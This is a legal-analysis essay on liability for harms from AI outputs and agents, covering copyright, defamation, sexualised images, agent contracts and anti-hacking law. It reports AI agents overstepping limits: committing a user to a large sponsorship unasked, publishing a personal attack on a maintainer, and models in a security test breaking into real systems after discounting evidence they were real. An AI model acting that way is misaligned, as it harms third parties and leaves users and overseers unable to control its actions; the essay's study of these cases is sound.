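Some AI outputs do harm even if nobody acts on them. A copied song infringes copyright as soon as the system produces it, and a fake nude photograph humiliates its subject as soon as somebody sees it. In these cases the user's instruction comes before the wrong, so it cannot intervene between the wrong and the injury. Courts have to decide who copied the song, published the falsehood or made the image. AI companies usually argue that the user did, by typing the prompt.

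### Plain requests

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) explains that ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in answer to simple questions. According to the law firm CMS, OpenAI replied that its models learn statistical patterns and do not store lyrics. It argued that the user was responsible for any infringement, since the models generate each answer from a prompt.

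The Munich court rejected this defence in November 2025. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reproduces the court's press release, which gives the reasons. OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics and was responsible for their architecture and for what they memorised. The users had typed only simple prompts, so the models largely determined the output.

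The court also found that the models contained infringing copies before anyone asked them for a song. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court treated the memorised lyrics inside the model as one reproduction and the answer to the user as another. On that view, the user retrieves a copy that the company has already made. The argument would be weaker for an output that the model did not memorise from any one source. The ruling came from a court of first instance and was open to appeal.

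A week earlier, the English High Court had rejected a similar defence in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Some early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, put distorted copies of Getty's watermarks on their pictures. A company infringes a trade mark only if the company itself uses the mark in the course of trade, and Stability argued that its users controlled the pictures through their prompts. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith disagreed, because the users had not asked for a watermark and whether one appeared depended on the model's training, which they could not control.

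Getty's victory was small. The judge called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope", and there was no evidence that anyone in the UK had produced a watermark with later versions of Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim that the pictures infringed copyright after Stability blocked the relevant prompts, so the judgment does not determine who copies a photograph when a user deliberately asks for it. The judge differed from the Munich court in holding that Stable Diffusion did not contain copies of the images used to train it.

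### A request that names the article

In *Like Company v Google*, the user asked for a particular publisher's work. A Hungarian news site had reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, and somebody asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the article. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, writes that the publisher typed this prompt itself as a test, while Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that the user is unknown. Gemini's summary mentioned a special 25-metre pool that was not in the article.

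The publisher, Like Company, relied on a right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their articles. Among other things, the Hungarian court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the chatbot's provider reproduces an article when the chatbot displays the article's content in response to an instruction that refers to it. IE-Forum published the full question.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he distinguished the facts in an article, which anyone may repeat, from the way the article expresses them. In his view, an AI's answer can infringe if it reuses that expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is then responsible if such use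 is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter the use credibly and effectively.

The second situation resembles the Court of Justice's approach to user-uploaded videos. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court held that a platform may itself infringe copyright if it knows in general terms that infringement is occurring and does not take the technical measures expected of a reasonably diligent operator. Szpunar's first situation is a greater threat to chatbot companies. Google built Gemini to look up web pages and use them in its answers, so it would struggle to argue that a user who asks for a summary of a news article is misusing the product.

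Google may still win, because Rijo reports that Szpunar thought the dolphin summary probably did not infringe. Szpunar's opinion does not bind the judges, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as under deliberation.

### Who makes the copy in American law?

American copyright law separates direct infringers, who make the copy, from those who are liable for someone else's copying. A direct infringer is liable even if it was careful and did not know that it was infringing. Courts therefore developed the requirement of volitional conduct to protect companies whose machines copy automatically. To be directly liable, the defendant must have done something that amounts to making the copy, beyond owning the system that made it.

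The requirement comes from *Religious Technology Center v Netcom* (1995), in which a critic of Scientology posted church texts to an online discussion group. Netcom's computers copied the posts automatically, as they did every other post, and the court held that this did not make Netcom a direct infringer. In *Cartoon Network v CSC Holdings* (2008), usually called *Cablevision*, a cable company let customers record programmes on the company's hard drives. A federal appeals court held that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. It compared the company to a shop that lets customers use its photocopier, rather than one whose employees make copies on request.

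Somebody who uses a photocopier has to supply the original, but somebody who asks ChatGPT for a song's lyrics usually doesn't have them. This weakens the comparison to a photocopier, which an AI company will naturally prefer. Justice Scalia made a more useful distinction in his dissent in *American Broadcasting Companies v Aereo* (2014), a case about a service that streamed television to its customers. He wrote that a video-on-demand service can be a direct infringer even though the customer presses play, because it chooses the films it offers, whereas the owner of a copy shop does not choose what customers copy. The majority did not adopt his test and held Aereo liable because it closely resembled a cable company.

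Under Scalia's approach, the outcome of a case about an AI model would depend on who supplied the protected material. If a user asks for "a cartoon mouse" and gets Mickey Mouse, the model supplied both the character and the drawing. If the user names Mickey Mouse, the user chose the character, but the model still supplied the drawing, much as a video-on-demand service supplies the film. The company's defence is strongest when the user uploads a picture and asks for a copy with a different background. Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* (2026) noted in July that courts had not yet addressed infringement by users who put protected works into their prompts.

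When an AI agent copies a work, there may be nobody who counts as having made the copy. In the market-report example from Mukherjee and Chang, the user's instruction is too remote to be an act of copying. If the developer could also argue that it made no choice, there would be no direct infringer, and so no infringement for which anyone else could be liable. This is a good reason not to interpret the requirement for direct infringement as depending on who made the last human decision.

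### Why *Cox* makes that question more important

In *Cox Communications v Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the Supreme Court made it much harder to hold a company liable for a user's copying. Cox, an internet provider, had received more than 160,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally, but disconnected very few of them. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the damages but agreed that Cox had contributed to the infringement.

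The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that finding in March 2026. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement or that it sold a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither, because internet access has substantial lawful uses, as the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* explains. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but would have kept other forms of liability open, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox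 Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

Commentators disagree about what the Supreme Court's *Cox* ruling means for AI. Publishers Weekly's *SCOTUS's Cox Ruling May Open New Door for Publishers Fighting AI LLMs* suggests that a language model differs from a neutral internet connection because companies train it specifically to write like a human author. AEI's *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* takes the opposite view. In 1984, the Court protected the maker of a video recorder that many customers used lawfully, and AEI reads *Cox* as extending this protection to companies that have ongoing relationships with their customers and could monitor them.

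AEI has the better argument on contributory liability. Copyright does not protect an author's style, so training a model to write like a novelist does not tailor it to infringement. A general-purpose chatbot also has many lawful uses. The Publishers Weekly argument is stronger as a claim of direct infringement, because an AI company's model produces the copy itself, while Cox carried files that its subscribers had chosen to share.

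After *Cox*, liability depends largely on who made the copy. If the company did, it is liable without proof of intent, unless it has a defence such as fair use. If the user did, the copyright owner usually has to prove that the company intended infringement. The company's power to monitor its users also matters less than it would under Szpunar's test, because failing to stop known infringers is not enough to show intent.

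Holland & Knight (2026) points out that *Cox* left vicarious liability untouched, so copyright holders could still bring that claim. In copyright law, a company is vicariously liable if it could stop an infringement but instead profits directly from it. Most AI companies that host their models could refuse a request, but direct profit is harder to prove. The appeals court had rejected the vicarious liability claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same fee whether or not they infringed.

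### False statements about real people

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation, and the claimant must show that the defendant published it to someone other than the claimant. A chatbot's answer to a single user can count as publication. If the user then repeats the statement in public, that is a second publication, and the user may be liable for it too.

In *Walters v OpenAI* (2025), a journalist named Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link and asked it to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights. ChatGPT warned him that it could not open the page, but then produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host unconnected to the case, was accused of embezzlement. Riehl doubted the summary, soon found that it was false and never published it.

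A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She found that a reasonable reader who had seen the warnings and knew what Riehl knew would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters also had no evidence that OpenAI had been careless or had known the statement was false, and he had suffered no loss for which he could recover. Riehl's side of the conversation mattered mainly as evidence of what he would have believed, and the judge did not need to treat him as the author. The decision would therefore help OpenAI much less against someone who was fired because his employer believed a similar answer.

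A Hamburg court was harsher on Elon Musk's company xAI in September 2025. It issued a preliminary order forbidding xAI to repeat a false claim by its chatbot, Grok, that taxpayers financed the campaign group Campact. Although a user had prompted the post, the court treated xAI as having adopted the claim because Grok had posted it from its own account on the social network X.

Differences in the facts and the law help reconcile the two decisions. Riehl saw a private answer and disbelieved it, while Grok's post was public. Walters also wanted damages, for which American law required him to prove fault, while a German court can forbid a false statement without finding the speaker careless. The Hamburg order was preliminary, so it is weak authority for making AI companies pay compensation whenever a chatbot gets a fact wrong.

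A user who republishes a chatbot's falsehood may be completely innocent. Pearson, in *Whodunit?*, imagines an elderly blogger who unknowingly relies on AI for a scandalous story, posts it and gets sued. He would protect users who are careless but not those who act recklessly or deliberately, partly because this would encourage AI companies to filter out such errors. But a developer might escape liability, as OpenAI did in *Walters*, by warning the blogger that the chatbot's answers are unreliable. The blog's readers never see that warning, and the person defamed would then have nobody to sue.

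### Prompts designed to extract a copy

Some users write prompts only to make a model misbehave, and companies have a much better argument that these users are responsible for the result. The best-known dispute is between OpenAI and *The New York Times*, which sued in December 2023 and attached examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages of its articles. OpenAI accused the newspaper of paying someone to hack its products. It said the examples took tens of thousands of attempts and relied on deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. The newspaper replied that it had only used the product to look for evidence of copying.

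Both points can be right. If a model completes an article after a user supplies the opening paragraphs, it has probably memorised the article. Under the Munich court's reasoning, that memorisation already infringes copyright, regardless of how the claimant exposed it. But the examples are poor evidence that ordinary readers get free articles from ChatGPT, which the newspaper would need to show if it claimed to have lost subscribers that way.

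Stability made a similar complaint about Getty's test prompts, some of which copied captions from Getty's website. The judge therefore considered whether real users in the UK would have produced watermarks, and found that some had with the early versions. In *Concord Music Group v Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California at first dismissed a claim that Anthropic had contributed to its users' infringement, partly because the music publishers had written the prompts behind their examples themselves. She later let an amended claim continue, but both rulings came before *Cox*.

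Under a related rule in defamation law, a person who invites a false statement about himself in order to sue over it generally cannot do so, because he consented to the publication. Someone who coaxes a chatbot into calling him a thief therefore has no good claim over that conversation, although it may help him to show that the chatbot has told other people the same thing.

Under Szpunar's test, an adversarial prompt would matter mainly as evidence about the company's safeguards. Credible and effective measures need not be perfect, so a single success after thousands of attempts would prove little. It would be much more damaging to the company's defence if the trick had circulated online for months and the company had done nothing about it.

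### Explicit requests for sexualised images

In *St. Clair v X.AI Holdings*, the writer Ashley St. Clair alleges that Grok altered photographs of her into sexually explicit and demeaning images when users asked it to, without their having to trick it. She sued only the company, and Stone (2026) points out in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* that her complaint does not identify the users. The complaint combines ordinary product claims, such as defective design and failure to warn, with claims for negligence, public nuisance, invasion of privacy and intentional infliction of emotional distress.

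If the allegations are true, the users are clearly responsible, because they chose the victim and asked for the abuse. They are to blame in a way that someone asking for song lyrics is not. But xAI may still share responsibility, since users who ask for such images often could not make them without an image generator. The design claim also fits the facts well, because requests to undress real people are predictable and fairly narrow, and a company can refuse them without making its product much less useful. The claim of intentional infliction is harder to prove, since St. Clair must show that xAI itself acted intentionally or recklessly.

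Whether Section 230 protects xAI also depends on who created the content. The statute shields online services from liability only for information that somebody else provided, and it counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information as a provider. xAI could argue that the users supplied both the photograph and the idea. St. Clair could reply that Grok made the part that harmed her, and hers is the better reading of "in part". Justice Gorsuch suggested something similar during argument in *Gonzalez v Google* in 2023, saying that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection, but his remark was not a ruling.

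### What carries over to physical injury?

Someone who is physically injured can use parts of this reasoning. The courts in *GEMA* and *Getty* considered who controlled the model's training and whether the user had asked for the feature that led to the dispute. A patient who asks an ordinary question about a medicine and is told a poisonous dose didn't ask for that dose. If the developer argues that the patient "generated" the answer, the patient can reply that courts have already rejected this argument, for a song in *GEMA* and a watermark in *Getty*.

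Winning that argument helps the patient less than it helped GEMA. Once the Munich court had decided that OpenAI made the copies, the infringement was established, and the court could order OpenAI to stop without finding any fault, although German law does require fault for damages. A dangerous answer is not a legal wrong in itself, so the patient must still prove that the developer owed a duty and was careless, and that the injury was within the scope of its liability. If the patient gives the dose to somebody else, that person's claim could also fail because the patient chose to give it.

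Defamation cases are more like physical injury cases when someone repeats the falsehood. Under the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Torts, the original publisher can be liable for harm from a repetition that it should reasonably have expected. So if a chatbot gives a journalist a false story, its developer may face much the same question about the journalist's choice to repeat it as it would about someone's choice to follow the chatbot's bad medical advice.

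*Cox* helps AI companies less than they might hope. The Supreme Court was deciding when one party is liable for another's copyright infringement, and its requirement of intent resembles the aiding and abetting rule that protected the social media companies in *Taamneh*. A negligence claim concerns the company's own carelessness, so the injured person does not have to prove intent. *St. Clair* could therefore be the most useful of these cases to injured people, since a court ruling on its design and negligence claims would have to address whether a company must guard against users who ask for exactly the harm that follows.

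## Who is liable when an AI agent goes beyond its instructions?

An AI agent given a harmless task may also do things its user did not ask for, whereas the users in *St. Clair* allegedly asked for the images that did the harm. In March 2026, *The New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to find him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it wrote to people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

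If Heyneman had sent a human assistant who did the same thing, a court would have had centuries of law to apply.

### Human agents, employees and contractors

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under that person's control. A principal must honour a contract if the agent had actual authority to make it, meaning that the agent reasonably believed, from what the principal had said or done, that the principal wanted it. An assistant sent to arrange meetings could reasonably think that this covered hiring a small room, but not agreeing to a $31,000 sponsorship.

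The principal may have to honour the contract anyway, because of apparent authority. This protects an outsider who reasonably believes the agent has authority, provided the belief comes from something the principal said or did. If Heyneman had introduced the assistant to the organisers as his head of sponsorship, they could probably hold Heyneman to the deal. The assistant's own claims about his authority would not be enough. If the assistant had neither actual nor apparent authority, the organisers could usually sue him for claiming a power he did not have.

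When an employee injures someone, the employer is vicariously liable if the wrong was within the scope of the employee's job, even if the employer's instructions forbade it. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses. One driver did so and caused an accident, and the company was liable because he was still doing its work, even though he did it badly.

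The employer is not liable if the employee has stopped doing the employer's work altogether. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English judge said that a master would not be liable for a servant who ran somebody over while "on a frolic of his own". Lawyers contrast a frolic with a detour, a small departure from the job for which the employer is still liable. Under the American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement on agency, which Ramakrishnan quotes, an act is outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

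Someone who hires an independent contractor generally isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness. The usual test is whether the customer controls how the work is done. A householder tells a plumber to fix a leak but not how to hold the blowtorch, so if the plumber burns down the house next door, the neighbour must normally sue the plumber. The customer can still be liable for choosing an obviously incompetent contractor, ordering the dangerous method or commissioning especially dangerous work.

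### Where the comparison with AI fails

All of these rules assume that the person who did the wrong is also liable. The neighbour can sue the plumber, and the victim of a frolic can sue the employee, so the only question is whether a second person must pay too. An AI agent has no assets and no liability of its own. If a court finds the user not liable because the AI agent went on a frolic, the victim has nobody to sue unless the developer is liable. The court would have to base the developer's liability on something other than the law on frolics.

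An AI agent also cannot agree to serve someone, as the legal definition of an agent requires. A comment in the 2006 Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, and gives a malfunction the same legal consequences as the malfunction of any other tool, even if neither the designer nor the user anticipated it. The comment was written for much simpler software. But if a court followed it today, the court would start by treating Heyneman as the user of a faulty tool, not as the employer of a disobedient assistant.

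The rules on authority carry over better, because they depend mostly on what the principal did and what the outsider reasonably believed. American statutes on electronic transactions allow a program to make a contract that no human has reviewed. The Davos organisers could argue that Heyneman, by letting the AI agent write in his name, led them to believe that its promises were his. He could reply that a sensible organiser would want to hear from a human before relying on a promise of $31,000. His reply would be stronger if the organisers knew they were dealing with software.

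A business is less able to make such arguments about its own chatbot. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died booked flights after reading, in a reply from the airline's chatbot, that he could claim the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

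The tribunal rejected that argument. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that a customer had no reason to check one part against another. It awarded C$650.88 plus interest and fees for negligent misrepresentation. This was a small claim, and the decision does not bind any court. It was also an easy case, because the airline ran the chatbot and the chatbot misstated the airline's own policy. In the Davos case, one company supplied the AI agent and somebody else gave it the task.

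### Finding the step where the plans diverged

Yao proposes a method for such cases that relies on the AI agent's interaction log, a timed record of what the user typed and approved, what the system produced and which tools it used. The method draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of acting together, in which people intend the joint activity, fit their plans together, respond to each other, stay committed to the activity and know these things about each other. In Yao's view, AI systems don't really do this but imitate it well enough that people delegate to them and stop checking, so a court should look for the point at which the system's actions diverged from the user's plan.

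The method distinguishes three types of interaction:

- **Tool use.** The person controls each step, as with a calculator or a text editor. Ordinary product law applies.
- **Collaborative planning.** Usually the person sets a goal and the AI agent chooses how to reach it. It can also work the other way, when the system makes a recommendation and a person carries it out, as happened with lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.
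- **Autonomous drift.** The system pursues something that the person never asked for. Yao's example, based on the allegations in *Garcia*, is a companion chatbot that gradually starts encouraging self-harm without any request from the user.

A court would classify the harmful step rather than the whole conversation, by putting four questions to the log:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or tool uses connect that goal to the harmful step, as a means to an end?
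3. Was the step within the system's declared abilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the system do something high-risk without asking first, such as an act that was irreversible, affected other people or had legal consequences?

If the harmful step was a means to the user's goal, the case is collaborative planning, even if the user never authorised that step. Yao would apply the control test and treat the user like someone who has hired a contractor. If nothing connects the step to the goal, the case is drift. Drift counts as a frolic by the system, so the user is not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. A high-risk act creates a duty to get the user's confirmation but doesn't by itself determine which category the case falls into.

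In the Davos case, the sponsorship was a means of getting Heyneman into the event, so the case counts as collaborative planning. He chose the goal but not the contacts, the negotiating position or the price, and a general request for meetings does not authorise a five-figure commitment. On Yao's analysis, the developer or deployer may therefore be liable if it let the system negotiate without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. Heyneman would bear part of the loss if he had knowingly given the system a general power to make contracts or payments.

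In the other main example, a volunteer who maintains a piece of software reported in February 2026 that an AI agent had written and published a personal attack on him after he rejected its change to the code. The person running the agent had reportedly told it to find bugs, submit fixes, respond to comments and blog about its work, had given it very little further instruction and had not read the post before it appeared.

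Yao splits this case into stages. Setting the AI agent to work was collaborative planning, writing the attack was closer to drift, and publishing it without review raised the same question about confirmation as the Davos deal. The operator's liability depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether there were warning signs. A developer or deployer may be mainly responsible if it built a system that could publish accusations about real people without separate permission or review.

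Some of the precautions this would require already exist. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex can ask for approval before they run commands or use the network. Yao argues that these checks guard against technical damage, and that developers should add similar ones for large payments and for factual claims about other people.

### Does the user escape too easily?

The control test gives users an incentive to supervise AI agents less. A user who checks every message an agent sends has controlled the means and may be liable for the messages, while one who gives a vague instruction and leaves the agent unsupervised has only set a goal. This is tolerable with human contractors because they are competent adults who can be sued. An AI agent is not, and its user may know that it makes mistakes.

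Yao has a partial answer. A user who switches on an autonomous mode after a clear and specific warning has made a choice, which the log will record and which may increase the user's share of the fault. But that choice cannot cover everything the agent does. For example, a user who lets the agent send replies without review has not given it permission to invent defamatory claims about a stranger.

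Courts could go further by using the exceptions to the contractor rule. A person who gives an unreliable AI agent access to a bank account or a public blog resembles a customer who hires an incompetent contractor for dangerous work. The blog's operator might also be liable as its publisher, although an American court would still require at least carelessness. Neither approach depends on whether the operator controlled the post's wording, and both seem fairer to the maintainer than a rule that excuses by default the person who deployed the agent.

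The second question about the log is also easier to manipulate than it looks. The attack on the maintainer could have been meant to press him to accept the code, in which case it served the operator's goal and was not drift. It could equally have been a new project unrelated to fixing bugs. Courts face the same difficulty when they decide how generally to describe a risk, and a log will not always resolve it. A system's written explanation of its steps also may not accurately describe how it arrived at them.

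The developer or deployer usually holds the log, and may also be the defendant. Yao recognises this conflict and suggests that when records are missing or selective, a court should infer that they would have hurt the party that controlled them, or make that party prove its case. That is sensible when a company hosts the system. But people can run some AI agents on their own computers, so the operator may hold the records, and the victim may not know who the operator is. In the maintainer's case, the operator came forward, but anonymously.

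Heyneman's more basic problem, which no log can solve, is that his loss was purely financial. American negligence law seldom compensates such losses, and product liability generally does not cover them. He would probably have to rely on his contract with the company that supplied the AI agent, and that contract may well put the risk on him.

### Wrongs that require an intention

Some wrongs require a particular state of mind. Fraud, for example, generally requires a speaker who knows that a statement is false or does not care whether it is true. A company that replaced a dishonest salesman with a program that produced the same false statements might therefore improve its legal position, because nobody would have the required state of mind.

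Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin object to this result in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They argue that the law should judge what AI systems do by objective standards, such as reasonable care, rather than look for intentions inside them. It should hold the people and companies that design, deploy and use the systems responsible for reducing the risks. In their view, a business should not owe less care because it uses an AI agent instead of a human one.

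Ramakrishnan disagrees about intentions. He thinks an AI agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the legally relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. If such a system hired a hitman, a court could straightforwardly call that an intentional wrong. The disagreement has limited practical effect, since a human or a company has to pay on either view. It matters most when a statute or an old rule requires intention and a judge does not feel free to substitute an objective standard.

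Under Mukherjee and Chang's "operational agency" proposal, a court would use three observable features of an AI system as evidence. It would look at how the system pursued its goals in place of intent, what it could predict in place of foresight, and its safeguards in place of the standard of care. The court would then draw a graph connecting the system to the people and companies whose choices shaped it, and use it to divide responsibility among them. Mukherjee and Chang call this a legal fiction and compare it to the Roman rules on slaves, who could not be sued. A master was fully liable for business he had ordered a slave to do, but for dealings connected with the slave's business fund, he was liable only up to the fund's value.

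In the Davos case, the safeguards would be the most useful of the three features, because a missing spending limit is direct evidence of somebody's decision. The substitute for intent is more doubtful, because evidence that a system consistently pursued a fraudulent plan does not show that anyone at the developer wanted fraud. It might show that careful testing would have revealed the tendency, which is an argument about negligence.

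The proposal is also hard to reconcile with *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), which argues that human and AI contributions can become impossible to separate and that injury law should therefore move towards strict or no-fault schemes for whole enterprises or industries. If the contributions cannot be separated, a graph cannot produce reliable shares of responsibility. This is probably true of some long collaborations, but in the Davos case anyone can see which sentence Heyneman wrote and which commitment he did not write.

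Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes break-ins to which both people and AI models contributed. During security tests, Anthropic's Claude models were told that they were in a simulation and assigned to break into computer systems. A configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and in four incidents they broke into systems outside the test. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

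The instruction was innocent, because breaking into a simulated system is lawful. A claim that requires intentional access to somebody else's computer would be difficult, because the testers did not mean to reach a real one and the models are not legal persons. Negligence fits better, because a test environment is meant to keep a model away from real systems and a careful tester guards against gaps in it. The error that left such a gap would therefore hardly free Anthropic from liability, though if another firm had made it, the two might share the loss. Anthropic also could not rely on the models' recklessness as an independent cause, especially in California, where the statute AB 316 rules out the defence that an AI system acted autonomously. The owner of a hacked system would still have to prove a kind of damage that negligence law compensates.

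### Should a developer be liable like an employer?

Several scholars would make developers and users vicariously liable whenever an AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it. The victim would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Ramakrishnan objects that this rule would miss cases it should cover. Suppose an AI agent sent to buy party supplies defrauds a stranger in an unrelated deal. An employer would not normally be liable for an employee who did that. A developer also could not be liable as an employer for a model that someone else has downloaded and runs independently, just as a charity that trains a young man is not liable for what he does in a later job.

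He also argues that the rule would make liability depend on details that should not matter. Suppose a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible. If it made the answer up, a court might find it negligent. If it took the answer from a database that its developer had carelessly supplied, the chatbot may have behaved reasonably, and the developer would escape vicarious liability even though the developer was at fault. Or suppose a suicidal user confides in one of a company's models and a week later asks a different one for dangerous information. The second model had no information about the first conversation, so it was not negligent, but the company could have connected the two.

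Deciding whether a model was "negligent" is difficult. A court could compare a diagnostic system's error rate with that of competent doctors. But once nearly all doctors use the system, their error rate will include its errors, and the comparison will always show that it performed normally. There is no obvious comparison for a general-purpose assistant that burns down a house while managing the heating and appliances.

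These examples make a convincing case against replacing negligence with vicarious liability, but a less convincing one against having both. Ramakrishnan's main objection to having both is that it would distort developers' choice of precautions. A developer could train a model to refuse suspicious requests, or verify customers' identities before giving them access to dangerous abilities. If the developer were liable for its model's negligence, it would have some reason to prefer the training even where identity checks worked better, because the training makes the *model* look careful. But the developer would still be liable in ordinary negligence for choosing the worse precaution, so the distortion may be small.

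Ramakrishnan accepts that vicarious liability has one real advantage, which is that it could help victims who are owed no duty of care under negligence law. He imagines a shop that uses an AI system to detain suspected thieves by locking the doors. If it locks in an innocent customer, she may have no claim against a careless developer, because most courts require false imprisonment to be intentional. He would rather extend the duty of care to conduct that closely resembles a serious human wrong. This would also reach a testing firm or data supplier whose gross carelessness contributed to the harm, even though nobody could plausibly call such a firm the AI system's employer. The extension is attractive, but judges would have to adopt it, and until they do, the customer may have a claim only against the shop.

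### *Amazon v. Perplexity*: permission from the user, refusal from the platform

An AI agent can follow its user's instructions exactly and still do something that a business has forbidden. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the store, and repeated this afterwards. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if it had identified itself, but Perplexity decided not to have it do so.

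Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if the customers had given theirs. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the lawyer Kieran McCarthy recalls having called the decision "a shockingly poor effort".

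The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order in August. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the statute punishes a person who accesses a computer, and that the assistant is a tool, not a person. On the evidence so far, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. Amazon's interpretation might also have made ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime, and courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused.

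The courts in *GEMA* and *Getty* refused to accept that the user was responsible, but nobody there had asked for a watermark, whereas Comet's users wanted the assistant to shop on Amazon. Smith also confined the ruling to the meaning of "access". The court did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what its assistant does, or whether evidence that Perplexity had more control over it would change the answer. The decision would therefore be weak support for a developer whose AI agent had injured somebody.

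Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider the ruling, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's servers did more than the judges believed, the question of control, which the judges left open, could decide the case.

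Amazon now relies more on contract. Smith noted that Amazon could still regulate its store through its terms of service, and in September the company blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, with a notice that unauthorised AI agents break terms its customers have agreed to. This approach fits the court's reasoning, but it is awkward for those customers. If the user is the one who accesses the store, the user has also broken the contract, even if Meta or Perplexity designed the assistant and decided how it would behave there.

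## Does a professional or business in the middle take over the liability?

A shopper who uses an AI assistant on Amazon isn't expected to check how it works, but the law already requires doctors and lawyers to use their own judgment before acting on advice. A developer that sells to them can argue that they were trained professionals whose job included catching the tool's mistakes. That argument seldom frees the developer of liability completely, because a professional's careless failure to catch a mistake is usually foreseeable. Under the ordinary rules, the injured person can therefore sue both of them. But drug law has an important exception, and some bills would give AI developers similar protection.

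### The learned intermediary rule

Makers of ordinary products must warn users, but makers of prescription drugs generally have to warn only the doctor. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, Judge Wisdom (1974) explained that these drugs are complex and that the doctor knows both the drug and the patient. The doctor is therefore a "learned intermediary" who weighs the risks for each patient. The same rule covers many medical devices. If the maker gives the doctor an adequate warning and the doctor doesn't pass it on, the patient can sue the doctor, but not the maker, for that failure.

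Unlike a maker that argues superseding cause, a maker using this defence does not need to show that the doctor's silence was unforeseeable, because it has done what its duty required. But the rule covers only warnings, so a developer that never properly tested its dosing software would have to defend that failure separately.

In 1970, a nurse at a public clinic in Texas gave Wyeth's oral polio vaccine to an eight-month-old girl, Anita Reyes, who developed polio about two weeks later. The nurse had read the warning in the package but did not mention it to Anita's mother. The court upheld a $200,000 verdict against Wyeth because nobody at the clinic had made an individual medical judgment about Anita, and Wyeth had reason to know that clinics gave out its vaccine this way.

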